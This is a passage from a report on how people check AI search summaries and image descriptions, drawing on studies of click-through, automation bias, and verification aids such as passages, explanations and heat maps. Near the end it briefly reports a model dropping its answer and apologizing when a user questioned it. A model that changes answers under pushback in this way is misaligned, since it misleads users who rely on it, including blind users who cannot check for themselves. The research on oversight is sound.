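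The audit's judges could not see the videos, so they would have marked a correct claim as unsupported if it relied on a figure that appeared in an on-screen chart but was never read aloud. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello therefore rechecked 997 claims, about half of which had counted as unsupported, by giving Gemini 3 Flash the video as well as the text. About 125 of the unsupported claims, or a quarter of them, were then judged supported, but most remained unsupported.

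That result shows that a transcript-only check can reject a true description of the picture. Such a check can also approve a misleading description if a speaker says one thing while the screen shows another. The result doesn't justify cutting the error rates in the table by a quarter, because the researchers chose a sample with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims.

Claims that shared more of their nouns with the video's text were much less likely to be judged unsupported. In statistical models that held the other measured features constant, the odds that a claim was judged unsupported were 5 to 21 times lower when all of its nouns matched the text than when none did. The method itself produces part of this effect, because judges who have only a text will naturally favour claims that resemble it. A claim about something visible but unspoken would share few nouns with the text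 and would likely be judged unsupported.

The audit checked only the claims Gemini made, so it could not detect omissions. For example, Gemini's answer could leave out a warning given in a video about a medicine. A reader could search a transcript for the warning, but would not find it if it appeared only on screen.

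## Why readers accept a summary without opening the source

Most AI search summaries link to their sources, so a reader who doubts one can usually check it. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of US adults said they read such summaries at least sometimes. Records of user behavior show that people rarely open the links.

### How often people look

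Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports on 900 American adults who let an app record their browsing in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. The median summary was 67 words long, and 88% cited three or more sources. On pages with a summary, people clicked one of the cited sources on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% on pages without a summary. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

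These figures may miss some checking. The researchers looked only at the next page each person visited and matched it against at most three cited sources, so they would have missed anyone who opened a source later. Summaries may also appear mostly on searches where people would rarely have clicked a result anyway. Google showed summaries for 60% of searches that began with a question word, and many such questions have short answers. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the same data for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits. The differences remained, but the researchers caution that observational data can't show that the summaries caused them.

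An experiment has shown that Google's AI summaries reduce clicks. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in January 2026 and had them install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid the summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of people in this group and in the control group noticed no change or were unsure.

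| Searches that triggered a summary | Summary visible | Summary hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

On searches that did not trigger a summary, the two groups behaved almost identically, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page. When the summary appeared lower down, people clicked about as often as without one, although Google chooses the position and may put summaries lower for different kinds of search. In a later account of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the summaries produced about 8% of all clicks. If that share holds for searches with a visible summary, people followed about three such links per 100 of those searches.

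People give much higher figures when asked about their own habits. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey about news, 42% of chatbot users said they always or often click through to the original sources, according to *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (The Online Citizen, 2026). The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* gives 4% from the same survey, as a share of all respondents in 27 markets rather than of chatbot users. The two figures are consistent if about one respondent in ten uses chatbots for news. In *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users in Britain said they click through to links. That figure comes from a study for a publishers' association, which has an interest in the answer. People who truthfully say they often click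 through can still leave most summaries unchecked.

People seem to open few sources even when asked to judge accuracy. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess answers from nine chatbots and recorded their clicks. The click rate was about 12% for ChatGPT's references and lower for the other chatbots', yet the students were mostly satisfied with the answers. Twelve students are too few for a reliable estimate, and some could probably judge the answers from what they already knew, since one question asked why leaves change colour in autumn.

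### When a check is worth making

Leaving a link unopened can be sensible. Someone who is idly wondering about an actor's age loses almost nothing if the summary is a year out. In general, a check pays for itself if

p × c × L > k

where p is the chance that the description contains an error that matters, c is the chance that the check catches it, L is the loss from acting on it, and k is the cost of checking.

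Suppose a wrong decision costs an insurance assessor £500, checking the AI's description against the photograph takes £5 worth of her time, and she would catch 80% of the errors that lead to a wrong decision. If 2% of descriptions contain such an error, checking saves her £8 on average, more than the £5 it costs. If she believes the rate is 0.5%, she expects to save only £2, so she accepts the description without opening the photograph. The break-even rate is 5 / (0.8 × 500), or 1.25%.

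The same formula, with other invented numbers, gives different answers for other readers.

| Case | Error rate | Chance of catching it | Loss | Expected saving | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the junction | 2% | 80% | £500 | £8 | £5 |
| Same photograph, but the error is an omission and she checks only what the text states | 2% | 5% | £500 | £0.50 | £5 |
| An hour of body-camera footage | 2% | 80% | £500 | £8 | £40 |
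| An idle question typed into a search engine | 2% | 80% | £1 | £0.02 | £0.25 |

The first check is worth making. The footage contains just as many errors, but watching it costs too much unless the loss exceeds £2,500, as it easily could with a criminal charge.

The assessor has to rely on her own estimate of the error rate, which may be wrong. If the true rate is 2% and she believes it is 0.5%, not checking costs her an average of £3 per description, and she won't notice this in her daily work. A reader who overrates a model stops checking, so she no longer collects the evidence that would correct her. If she had underrated it, she would have kept checking and discovered that it was better than she thought.

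She can get into this position through bad luck alone. With a 2% error rate and an 80% chance of catching each error, a single check has a 1.6% chance of turning one up. The chance that 50 checks in a row turn up nothing is

0.984⁵⁰ ≈ 0.45

so nearly half of all careful assessors would have found no errors after 50 photographs. If the errors are mostly omissions and she checks only what the text states, the model's record will look even better. The formula undervalues checking in this respect. It counts what a check saves on one description, but not what she learns from it about the next thousand.

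### Attention, past success and responsibility

Psychologists who study automation have found several reasons why people check less than they should, one of which is that checking competes with other work. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* distinguishes automation bias from *automation complacency*, the failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. An assessor with forty claims to close by Friday is in that situation, because any time she spends checking a photograph leaves less for her other claims.

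Readers might accept a summary without checking it even when they aren't busy. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias in people with only one task, typically a diagnosis, when the advice was complicated to verify. They also warn that the literature is fragmented and that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

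People also become less watchful after a system has performed well. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and they are at the end of a shift. This can cancel much of the benefit of a better model. Suppose the assessor's old model makes a serious error in 5% of descriptions. She checks every description and catches 80% of the errors, so 1% of descriptions mislead her. A new model makes a serious error in only 1.2% of descriptions, which is below her break-even rate, so she stops checking and all 1.2% mislead her.

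Her decision to stop checking may be reasonable, because checks and mistakes together used to cost her £10 per description, and mistakes alone now cost her £6. But drivers and cyclists don't benefit from the time she saves, and they are slightly more likely to be harmed by a wrong decision.

People may also hand over responsibility along with the work. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on patient safety, describes a "mental handover" that makes people less vigilant than they would be doing the task alone. With an AI-drafted police report, the officer, the supervisor and the prosecutor may each assume that one of the others has checked it against the recording. The formula also counts only the part of the loss that the reader expects to bear. If nine-tenths of the £500 falls on other people, a check saves the assessor 80 pence, so she has little reason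 to spend £5 on it. If she were held accountable for the whole loss, the same check would be worthwhile without any change to the model.

A reader who doesn't check the image may act on a hallucinated detail (an error of commission) or fail to act on something the description left out (an error of omission). Omissions may mislead people more easily. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that clinicians reportedly defer most to a machine when it advises that a case is normal. A description that doesn't mention the light has much the same effect as an explicit all-clear.

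In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 studies of automated advice, with a focus on healthcare. Most of the research showed that people performed better overall with the advice, but it also caused new errors. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, which would turn 20 wrong decisions in 100 into about 25. PSQH, citing the same review, says that clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for wrong advice 6–11% of the time.

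Experience does not reliably stop people from accepting a summary without checking it. People who are confident in their own decisions rely less on technology, but according to PSQH, familiarity with a system can also desensitize clinicians and lead them to doubt their instincts.

### Reading the summary first

A reader who opens the source after reading a summary may already have partly made up her mind. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this with Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews. They asked 278 people to rate four products, including a camera and a dog leash, as possible purchases for a friend. Each person rated every product three times: after reading the product description, after reading either the AI summary or some of the reviews, and after reading the other. The researchers rewrote summaries to reverse their verdicts, so a summary could praise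 a product that the reviews criticized.

The AI summaries had more influence when people read them before the reviews than after, while the reviews had about the same influence either way. The reviews could change a first impression formed from the summary, but not the reverse. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. People also rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them.

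It is encouraging that the source can still change the mind of someone who has read the summary first. But the experiment showed everyone the reviews, while a shopper on Amazon has to choose to read them. The reviews were also text, like the summary, so a contradiction was fairly easy to notice. A red lamp at the edge of a photograph is easier to miss, especially for an assessor who expects a green one.

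*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 2,004 people saw mock search pages on four disputed health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one that stressed either benefits or harms. Each kind of summary moved people's attitudes towards its position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to take a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Summaries that stressed harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while those that stressed benefits had no reliable effect on either. In several comparisons, people who generally trusted AI more were easier to persuade.

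People ought to respond to relevant information, so a change of attitude is not in itself a mistake. But people's attitudes moved further when a summary was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle, which is harder to defend because the information was the same. That effect was small, and it did not extend to their intentions or the policies they supported.

### With the image in view

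A reader who sees both versions may still believe the wrong one. PSQH describes a nurse who took a drug from an automated dispensing cabinet and noticed that the cabinet's screen differed from the patient's medication record. The nurse trusted the screen, and the patient received diltiazem, a heart drug, instead of Dilantin, which treats epilepsy. Staff discovered the error the next morning, when the patient had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

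*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the clearest experiment on images, a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. Each mammogram had a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

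| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All the radiologists had the mammogram in view and the training to read it. The inexperienced ones agreed with about 80% of the right suggestions. They also misread about 80% of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions, so they may have agreed with wrong suggestions as often as with right ones. The very experienced radiologists agreed with 82% of the right suggestions and at most 55% of the wrong ones, so they were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

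The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary practice because the suggestions did not come from a real product, and a system that is right ten times in a row and then wrong 30% of the time is unusually likely to mislead people. The figures also don't measure how well the same radiologists would have done without suggestions.

Other medical tasks provide evidence too. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which a language model's wrong advice biased physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Fluent text might make the problem worse by conveying more confidence than it deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?*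 describes this as plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

Radiologists who edit AI-drafted reports, like those Huang and colleagues studied in live care, have a different task. A radiologist can compare one suggested category with her own almost at once, but a draft may contain ten statements to confirm, and she also has to check for omissions. However, she can correct one bad sentence and keep the rest, and a product in clinical use is unlikely to be wrong 30% of the time. We therefore can't use the mammography results to estimate how many errors in drafts end up in patients' records.

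To measure how often radiologists miss mistakes in AI-drafted reports, researchers could plant known errors and omissions in the drafts and count how many remain after the radiologist edits them. Comparing the average quality of reports written with and without drafts would be less informative, because a few dangerous errors hardly change an average.

### Relying on a model that is usually right

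Much of this research counts it as a failure when someone follows wrong advice. But a reader who relies on a source more accurate than herself will sometimes follow it into a mistake, and she may still make fewer mistakes than she would alone. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that the model is right with probability a, that a reader who looks for herself is right with probability b, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the model is right is

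a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

| Question | Model right | Reader right | Chance that the model is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a complicated chart show? | 95% | 85% | 77% |
| Which lamp is lit at the junction? | 90% | 99% | 8% |

The accuracies are invented, but the first row resembles the results for documents and charts, where leading models now score higher than people. In that row, a reader who overrules the model whenever they disagree will be right 85% of the time instead of 95%. The same reader would do better to trust her own eyes about the traffic light. If glare on the lens would mislead both her and the model, their errors are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

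The mammography experiment somewhat supports this defence. A radiologist who accepted every suggestion in the second set would have been right about 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. If the rates in the table above apply to those 40, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of them, the moderately experienced about 64% and the very experienced about 71%. Most of them would have done better by accepting every suggestion. They also had a fair reason to trust the system after ten correct suggestions in a row.

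They lost points partly because they rejected about a fifth of the suggestions that were right. Parasuraman and Riley call relying too much on automation *misuse* and relying on it too little *disuse*, and the same person can do both. Some people resist AI answers altogether. In Agarwal and Sen's study, the extension redirected a third group's searches to Google's conversational AI Mode. Many in that group left the study early or installed other software to get around the redirection, though they may have disliked the interface without doubting the answers.

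Saving effort is another reason to rely on summaries, though Agarwal and Sen found little sign that users notice the benefit. Users for whom the extension hid summaries said information was just as easy to find and rated the results just as highly. These ratings don't show whether either group ended up with more accurate beliefs, because people who never discover an error have no reason to be dissatisfied.

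Researchers can't tell from a single mistake whether a reader was biased or just unlucky. They would have to change something that should affect how much she relies on the summary, or something that shouldn't, and see whether her behaviour changes.

| What the researchers change | If her reliance is justified | If it is bias |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the description is correct, with the source in view | She accepts correct descriptions much more often | She accepts both about equally often |
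| The loss from a mistake | She checks more when more is at stake | She checks equally often |
| The kind of question | She relies on the model less where its record is worse | She relies on it equally for everything |
| The position of the summary on the page | Her judgement stays the same | She gives the summary more weight at the top |

The inexperienced radiologists look biased by the first test, and the very experienced ones less so. Some of Xu and colleagues' participants also look biased by the last test, though only slightly. We can't tell whether the people who opened a cited source on only 1% of visits were biased, because the browsing records don't show whether the summaries were right or how much depended on them. An insurer could get better evidence about its own staff by adding a few descriptions with known errors to an assessor's ordinary files, with the photographs attached,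 and counting how many she catches before she closes the claim.

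## Which kinds of help let readers catch errors

An insurer that plants errors in its assessors' files could also vary the help that comes with each description, to see which kind lets assessors catch the most errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, ran a similar test with text. They asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had extracted from three news articles about research on threatened animals. Each article came with five answers: where the study took place, what technology it used, what threatened the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had a model write plausible errors, such as giving Alberta, Canada, as the location of a study done in Scotland.

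There were three groups of 54 participants. One group could open and search the whole article. Another saw only the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer. The third saw only a language model's explanation of the answer.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer (correct judgements only) | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
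| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that extracted the answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be chance (p = 0.08), and the groups were about equally confident in their judgements. But the people who saw explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, when only 70% were right. A manager who looked only at the first two rows might well miss this and choose the explanation, because it saves 20 seconds per answer and lowers accuracy by at most 5 points.

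### How many wrong answers each group caught

The share of wrong answers that each group caught follows from the table. Let c be that share, and let h be the share of right answers that the group accepted. Then

accuracy = 0.7h + 0.3c

acceptance = 0.7h + 0.3(1 − c)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes h and gives

c = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

| Calculated from the averages | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
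|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted, per 100 answers | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Right answers rejected, per 100 answers | 6 | 11 | 1 |

These percentages are calculated, because the paper plots each group's accuracy on the wrong answers without giving the numbers. Its statistical tests agree with the calculation. On wrong answers, the explanation group did significantly worse than the group with the whole article (by 1.18 standard deviations) and the group with passages (by 1.78). The paper reports no such test between passages and the whole article, so the gap between 81% and 74% may be chance. The people with passages may also have caught more errors because they were more suspicious of every answer, since they rejected more of the right ones too.

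Overall accuracy counts both kinds of mistake together, so it hides these differences and can favour the aid that is worst for catching errors. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and each group had behaved as it did, accuracy would have been 90% with the whole article, 84% with passages and 95% with explanations. Readers given explanations would have had the highest accuracy while still missing 59% of the errors.

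However, the 41% is weak evidence of how useful an honest second check would be. The researchers told participants that "a different AI will check the answer" and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, but they had prompted that model to justify the answer. Even so, it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. A model told to look for mistakes would probably have defended fewer of them. The experiment is a better guide to what happens when a reader asks a chatbot to justify what it has just told her.

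Irons and colleagues also excluded articles for which a participant had not opened the supporting material or, in the groups with passages and explanations, had opened it for fewer than four of the five answers. They replaced anyone who had two or more articles excluded. The results therefore measure how well people check answers once they open the supporting material, but most readers of AI search summaries never open a source. The participants were members of the public, and professionals who depend on the data might be harder to persuade.

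### Evidence and verdicts

Passages and explanations are both short texts beside an answer, but they had different effects. To explain this, Irons and colleagues point to older research on automation, in which tools that gather information tend to help people, while tools that recommend a decision make them worse at noticing errors. A paragraph about a Scottish forest contradicts the answer "Alberta, Canada" regardless of what the AI concluded. To use the paragraph, readers have to compare it with the answer, and in doing so they check the answer. They can accept an explanation's conclusion without comparing anything.

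Readers can't tell from a few passages whether a list or summary is complete. Three paragraphs can confirm that predators eat the animal's eggs, but they can't show whether the article mentions another threat further down. All three groups were about equally accurate on the location and the technology. The other three answers were lists or summaries, and on those, people with the whole article did significantly better than people with explanations. They also did somewhat better than people with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. People with passages rejected more of these answers than people with the whole article, perhaps because they were unwilling to approve what they couldn't confirm.

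An earlier fact-checking experiment found the same danger in explanations. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 people claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. GPT-3.5, a now very old OpenAI model, wrote the explanations, which were correct about whether the claim was true for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly.

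| What people saw with the claim | When the AI's explanation was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| The explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The explanation and the passages | 87% | 43% |
| AI arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

People shown a wrong explanation did worse than chance. Adding the passages did not significantly improve on the explanation alone, even though people spent 2.7 minutes per claim instead of 1.0. With only 16 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, it gives designers little reason to assume that evidence helps as much when shown with a confident verdict as it does alone.

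Seeing arguments for and against a claim made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but also when it was right. At the rates in the table, people shown both arguments would have judged about 69% of all claims correctly, compared with a measured 73% for people shown passages. The arguments are hard to judge because a model can write a convincing case for either side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. The supporting argument repeated this as fact and the opposing one gave his rank as fifth, so a reader who knew nothing about baseball had to decide which sounded better. Sometimes both arguments supported the same verdict, which was a useful clue.

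If the assessor read two fluent arguments about whether the light was red or green, she would learn that the light matters, which she would not learn from the silver-car sentence. She could then ignore both arguments and look at the photograph.

### Making a mistake easy to see

Some explanations help people reject wrong answers. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that an explanation helps if it makes checking the answer take much less effort than working it out. They tested this on 731 people in five experiments with mazes. A simulated AI suggested which of four exits led out, and it was right 80% of the time in most of the experiments.

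In some versions, a highlighted line showed the AI's route through the maze. On small and medium mazes, the line made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people with the line accepted fewer wrong exits, because following a line is much easier than solving a maze of that size. Written directions for the same route ("left, up, right") worked less well than the line and no better than no explanation. Readers had to trace the directions onto the maze themselves.

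In a small exploratory follow-up, the route line turned blue wherever it passed through a wall, as every wrong route did. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. The result is striking but hard to reproduce outside a maze. Software that can detect a route going through a wall could reject the route itself, and software that could detect that a traffic light was red would not describe it as green. A more realistic approach is to mark the claim on the picture, because an outline around the lamp that the model calls green is easier to check than the phrase "the signal to the left of the junction".

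The researchers also varied the reward for a correct answer. People accepted fewer wrong exits when it was 50 cents than when it was 1 cent, as one would expect if they weigh the effort of checking against the money it might save them.

### Deciding first

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognized and suggested a replacement. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different one. This is close to the assessor's problem, since the AI had missed the fact that mattered but people could check the photograph for it.

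The researchers tried three designs, which they call *cognitive forcing functions*. People either made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| Help | Right ingredient chosen when the AI had missed it | Right ingredient chosen over all meals |
|---|---|---|
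| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 57% |

When people saw the suggestion immediately, their success rate on the difficult meals fell from 49% to 8%, although the photograph was no harder to read. The forcing designs recovered a little under half of that loss. Over all meals, they did no better than showing the suggestion immediately, so a company that measured only average performance would see no reason to use them.

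People might complain about designs that require extra effort. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The extra effort mostly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work, and even they preferred the designs that didn't require it.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer may not suit every task. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people read a conversation and a document, then wrote a reply. Those who first had to compose their own reply relied less on the AI's version, but the researchers still judged the forcing designs unsuccessful as a remedy. They suggest using them only when the AI does not show high confidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate, their main evidence and their confidence before they see any AI output. It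 leaves open how this would affect reliance, because someone who starts with a wrong estimate may cling to it.

To decide first, the assessor would open the photograph and note who seems to have had right of way before reading the description. She would then have a good chance of seeing the red light. She would also lose most of the time the description saves, so an insurer might reserve the procedure for expensive claims and a random sample of the rest.

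### Telling the reader that the AI is unsure

A simpler approach is to warn the reader only about doubtful answers. One group in *To Trust or to Think* saw the AI's confidence in its suggestion as a percentage whenever that confidence was low. Their results did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the explanation. Expressing doubt in words may work better than giving a percentage. Irons and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and others in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced users' trust in an AI and made them more accurate.

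A warning based on a model's confidence works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. The models that Vo and colleagues tested reported high confidence in their answers about altered pictures, though most of those answers were wrong, so such a warning would rarely have appeared where a reader needed it. The warning can also flag only what the model says. A model may be quite sure that the car is silver, but showing that confidence would give the assessor no hint about a light the model never mentioned.

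### Boxes and heat maps on images

Readers can miss errors even with the whole picture beside a short statement. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed 40 volunteers images paired with short statements and gave them 15 seconds to find any word that did not match the image. Everyone who saw the word "cloudless" in one description spotted the mistake, but only one in five noticed that a boat in the same picture was not "made of wood". The median response to the boat statement took 2.3 seconds, so most people answered well before time ran out.

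After filtering, the researchers had 351 obvious errors and 219 elusive ones, which most people missed or took a long time to find. These counts don't measure how common elusive errors are in ordinary descriptions, because the researchers had told the model to speculate and left out errors of intermediate difficulty. The elusive errors, which readers need help to catch, tended to concern materials, small attributes and relations between neighbouring objects, while the obvious ones concerned the scene as a whole.

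Marking the right part of the picture can help. In *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?* (2024), people counted fish in images more accurately when correct boxes surrounded the fish, and took about as long as they did without boxes. A model's own boxes are less dependable. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) examined cases in which models had boxed the wrong object. In 81% of these cases for one small open model, the box covered another real object, which can make it look convincing at a glance. But if the assessor looks closely, she may see that the model has boxed the pedestrian signal rather than the traffic light. She could not have learned this from the words "the light is green".

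The most relevant test of whether visual aids help people reject wrong advice is *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), in which 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with suggestions from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some suggestions came with a written explanation, some with a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, some with both and some with neither.

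Across all the X-rays, the type of explanation made no significant difference. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 6.2% lower with text than with heat maps and 7.3% lower than with both. Text was most dangerous when it was factually correct but accompanied a wrong suggestion. People were then 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation. They still liked text best, and they judged the version with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the version with text, although the suggestions were equally accurate by design.

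The heat maps reduced the harm that text did, perhaps partly by making the AI look less impressive. But when a heat map pointed to sensible areas and the suggestion was wrong, or the reverse, people did worse than with no explanation. People took 43.1 seconds per X-ray with text and a heat map, compared with 42.8 with text alone.

Another visual aid may have increased reliance without improving judgement. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) asked 56 students, mostly computer scientists, to assess answers about short videos. Half also received an editable graph of the objects and events in the video, and 16 of those 28 changed or deleted something. Students with the graph were more willing to hand a similar task over to the AI completely, but their willingness matched their trust no better than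 the other students' did. The groups were small and uneven, and the researchers do not report whether the graph helped anyone find an error.

### What a crop can show

A developer could instead cut out the relevant part of the photograph, enlarge it and show it beside the statement. Like a passage retrieved from an article, this *crop* would give readers evidence without a verdict. It should make small details, such as the colour of a lamp or the material of a boat, easier to check. If the results for passages also hold for crops, they will work best for single facts and less well for questions that depend on the whole scene, such as who had right of way.

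For a recording, the equivalent is a short clip. It could save much more time, since Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello point out that a reader can search a web page for a passage in seconds but can't search a video that way. But the software has to choose where the clip starts. A two-second clip of the collision would confirm that the car hit the bicycle, but it might leave out the light changing a moment earlier.

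A crop has the same limitation. Software that crops the photograph based on the silver-car sentence will show the car and the bicycle but leave out the red light, which isn't in the sentence. The assessor might even have done better with the whole photograph, where she had some chance of noticing the light. Drawing a box on the full photograph keeps that chance, but it also draws her attention away from everything outside the box.

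The CSIRO experiment suggests a partial solution. Its software searched for passages using both the question and the answer, and the questions were the same for every article. An insurer could use a fixed list of questions for every photograph of a junction, including the colour of each signal. The software would produce a crop for each question, even if the description didn't mention its subject. The assessor would then see the lamp, or an empty space where the software had failed to find one. She would still miss any fact the list didn't cover.

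## How blind and low-vision people check descriptions they cannot compare with the image

A blind assessor cannot use an enlarged crop of the traffic light to check a description. For her, the description replaces looking, even when the photograph is open on her screen. Many blind and low-vision people are in this position several times a day and have had to find other ways to catch mistakes, so research with them is the best evidence on what readers can do when they cannot compare a description with the image.

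### What they gain, and how often the answers are wrong

Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 people an app that described their photographs and answered questions about them. They used it 551 times over two weeks in late 2024. A Paralympic athlete checked from a treadmill that her guide dog was still nearby, and a potter asked how his clay sculptures would look to sighted people. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 people who described feeling more independent and asking family and friends for help less often. In a survey of 86 people by Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, 56% said they mostly or always use only AI to identify a product when personal privacy is the main concern, but 54% leaned towards human help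 when safety was the main concern.

The app in the diary study ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. It first described each photograph in a single sentence, and 92% of these descriptions contained no hallucination. For about two-thirds of the photographs, people wanted more than that sentence, and they asked 549 questions that could be answered from the image. The app gave partly or wholly false answers to 22% of these questions, and to 35% of those about text and graphics. Some of the errors were hard to notice, such as giving a dose as 200 mg instead of 100 mg. The first descriptions were probably more accurate because they gave only the gist, while people asked about details.

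Users rated their trust in the app at 3.8 out of 5 on average. Low ratings typically came from people who had found a mistake straight away, by acting on the answer or asking someone. One man asked whether his cheese had blue mould, and the app answered that it had none, but a friend nearby could see the mould. If he had been alone, he would have had no reason to give that answer a low rating.

### Checking without looking

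In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people about how they check AI tools that describe images. The methods the interviewees described, and those reported in other studies, catch different mistakes.

| Method | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Touch or sound | The wrong kind of object | Differences that appear only on the label |
| Another photograph | Errors due to a bad angle or glare | Errors the model makes from every angle |
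| A second app | Errors that only one app makes | Errors that both make |
| Background knowledge | Implausible statements | Plausible errors, especially on unfamiliar subjects |
| A sighted person | Most visible errors and omissions | Whatever that person overlooks |

One interviewee's app described a package as a possible ice pop, but he could feel through the cellophane that it was corn on the cob. Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, tested how well blind people catch such errors when they can hold the object. Twelve blind participants held 15 household products, one at a time, while an app named them, correctly 76% of the time. On average, they caught only 49% of its mistakes, and going through the products a second time did not help. Some products, such as cans of Coke and Diet Coke, have the same shape and weight. The app was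 an older kind that only names objects, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models, but people using a newer model would still be unable to tell the two cans apart by touch.

Checking by touch also requires the object to be within reach. The assessor cannot feel the junction or take another photograph of the collision, and someone checking a description of a picture on social media cannot touch or rephotograph what it shows.

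People can photograph an object at hand again, which gives the model new evidence. One person interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes three or four pictures from different angles and believes the answer if it is "bottle" three times. Another asked a model whether a shirt was really red, and it apologized and changed its answer to maroon. Questioning the model this way gives weaker evidence than new photographs, because it may change an answer that was right. It may also repeat a mistake, as when a model described one man's white cane as a hiking pole and did so again when he questioned it.

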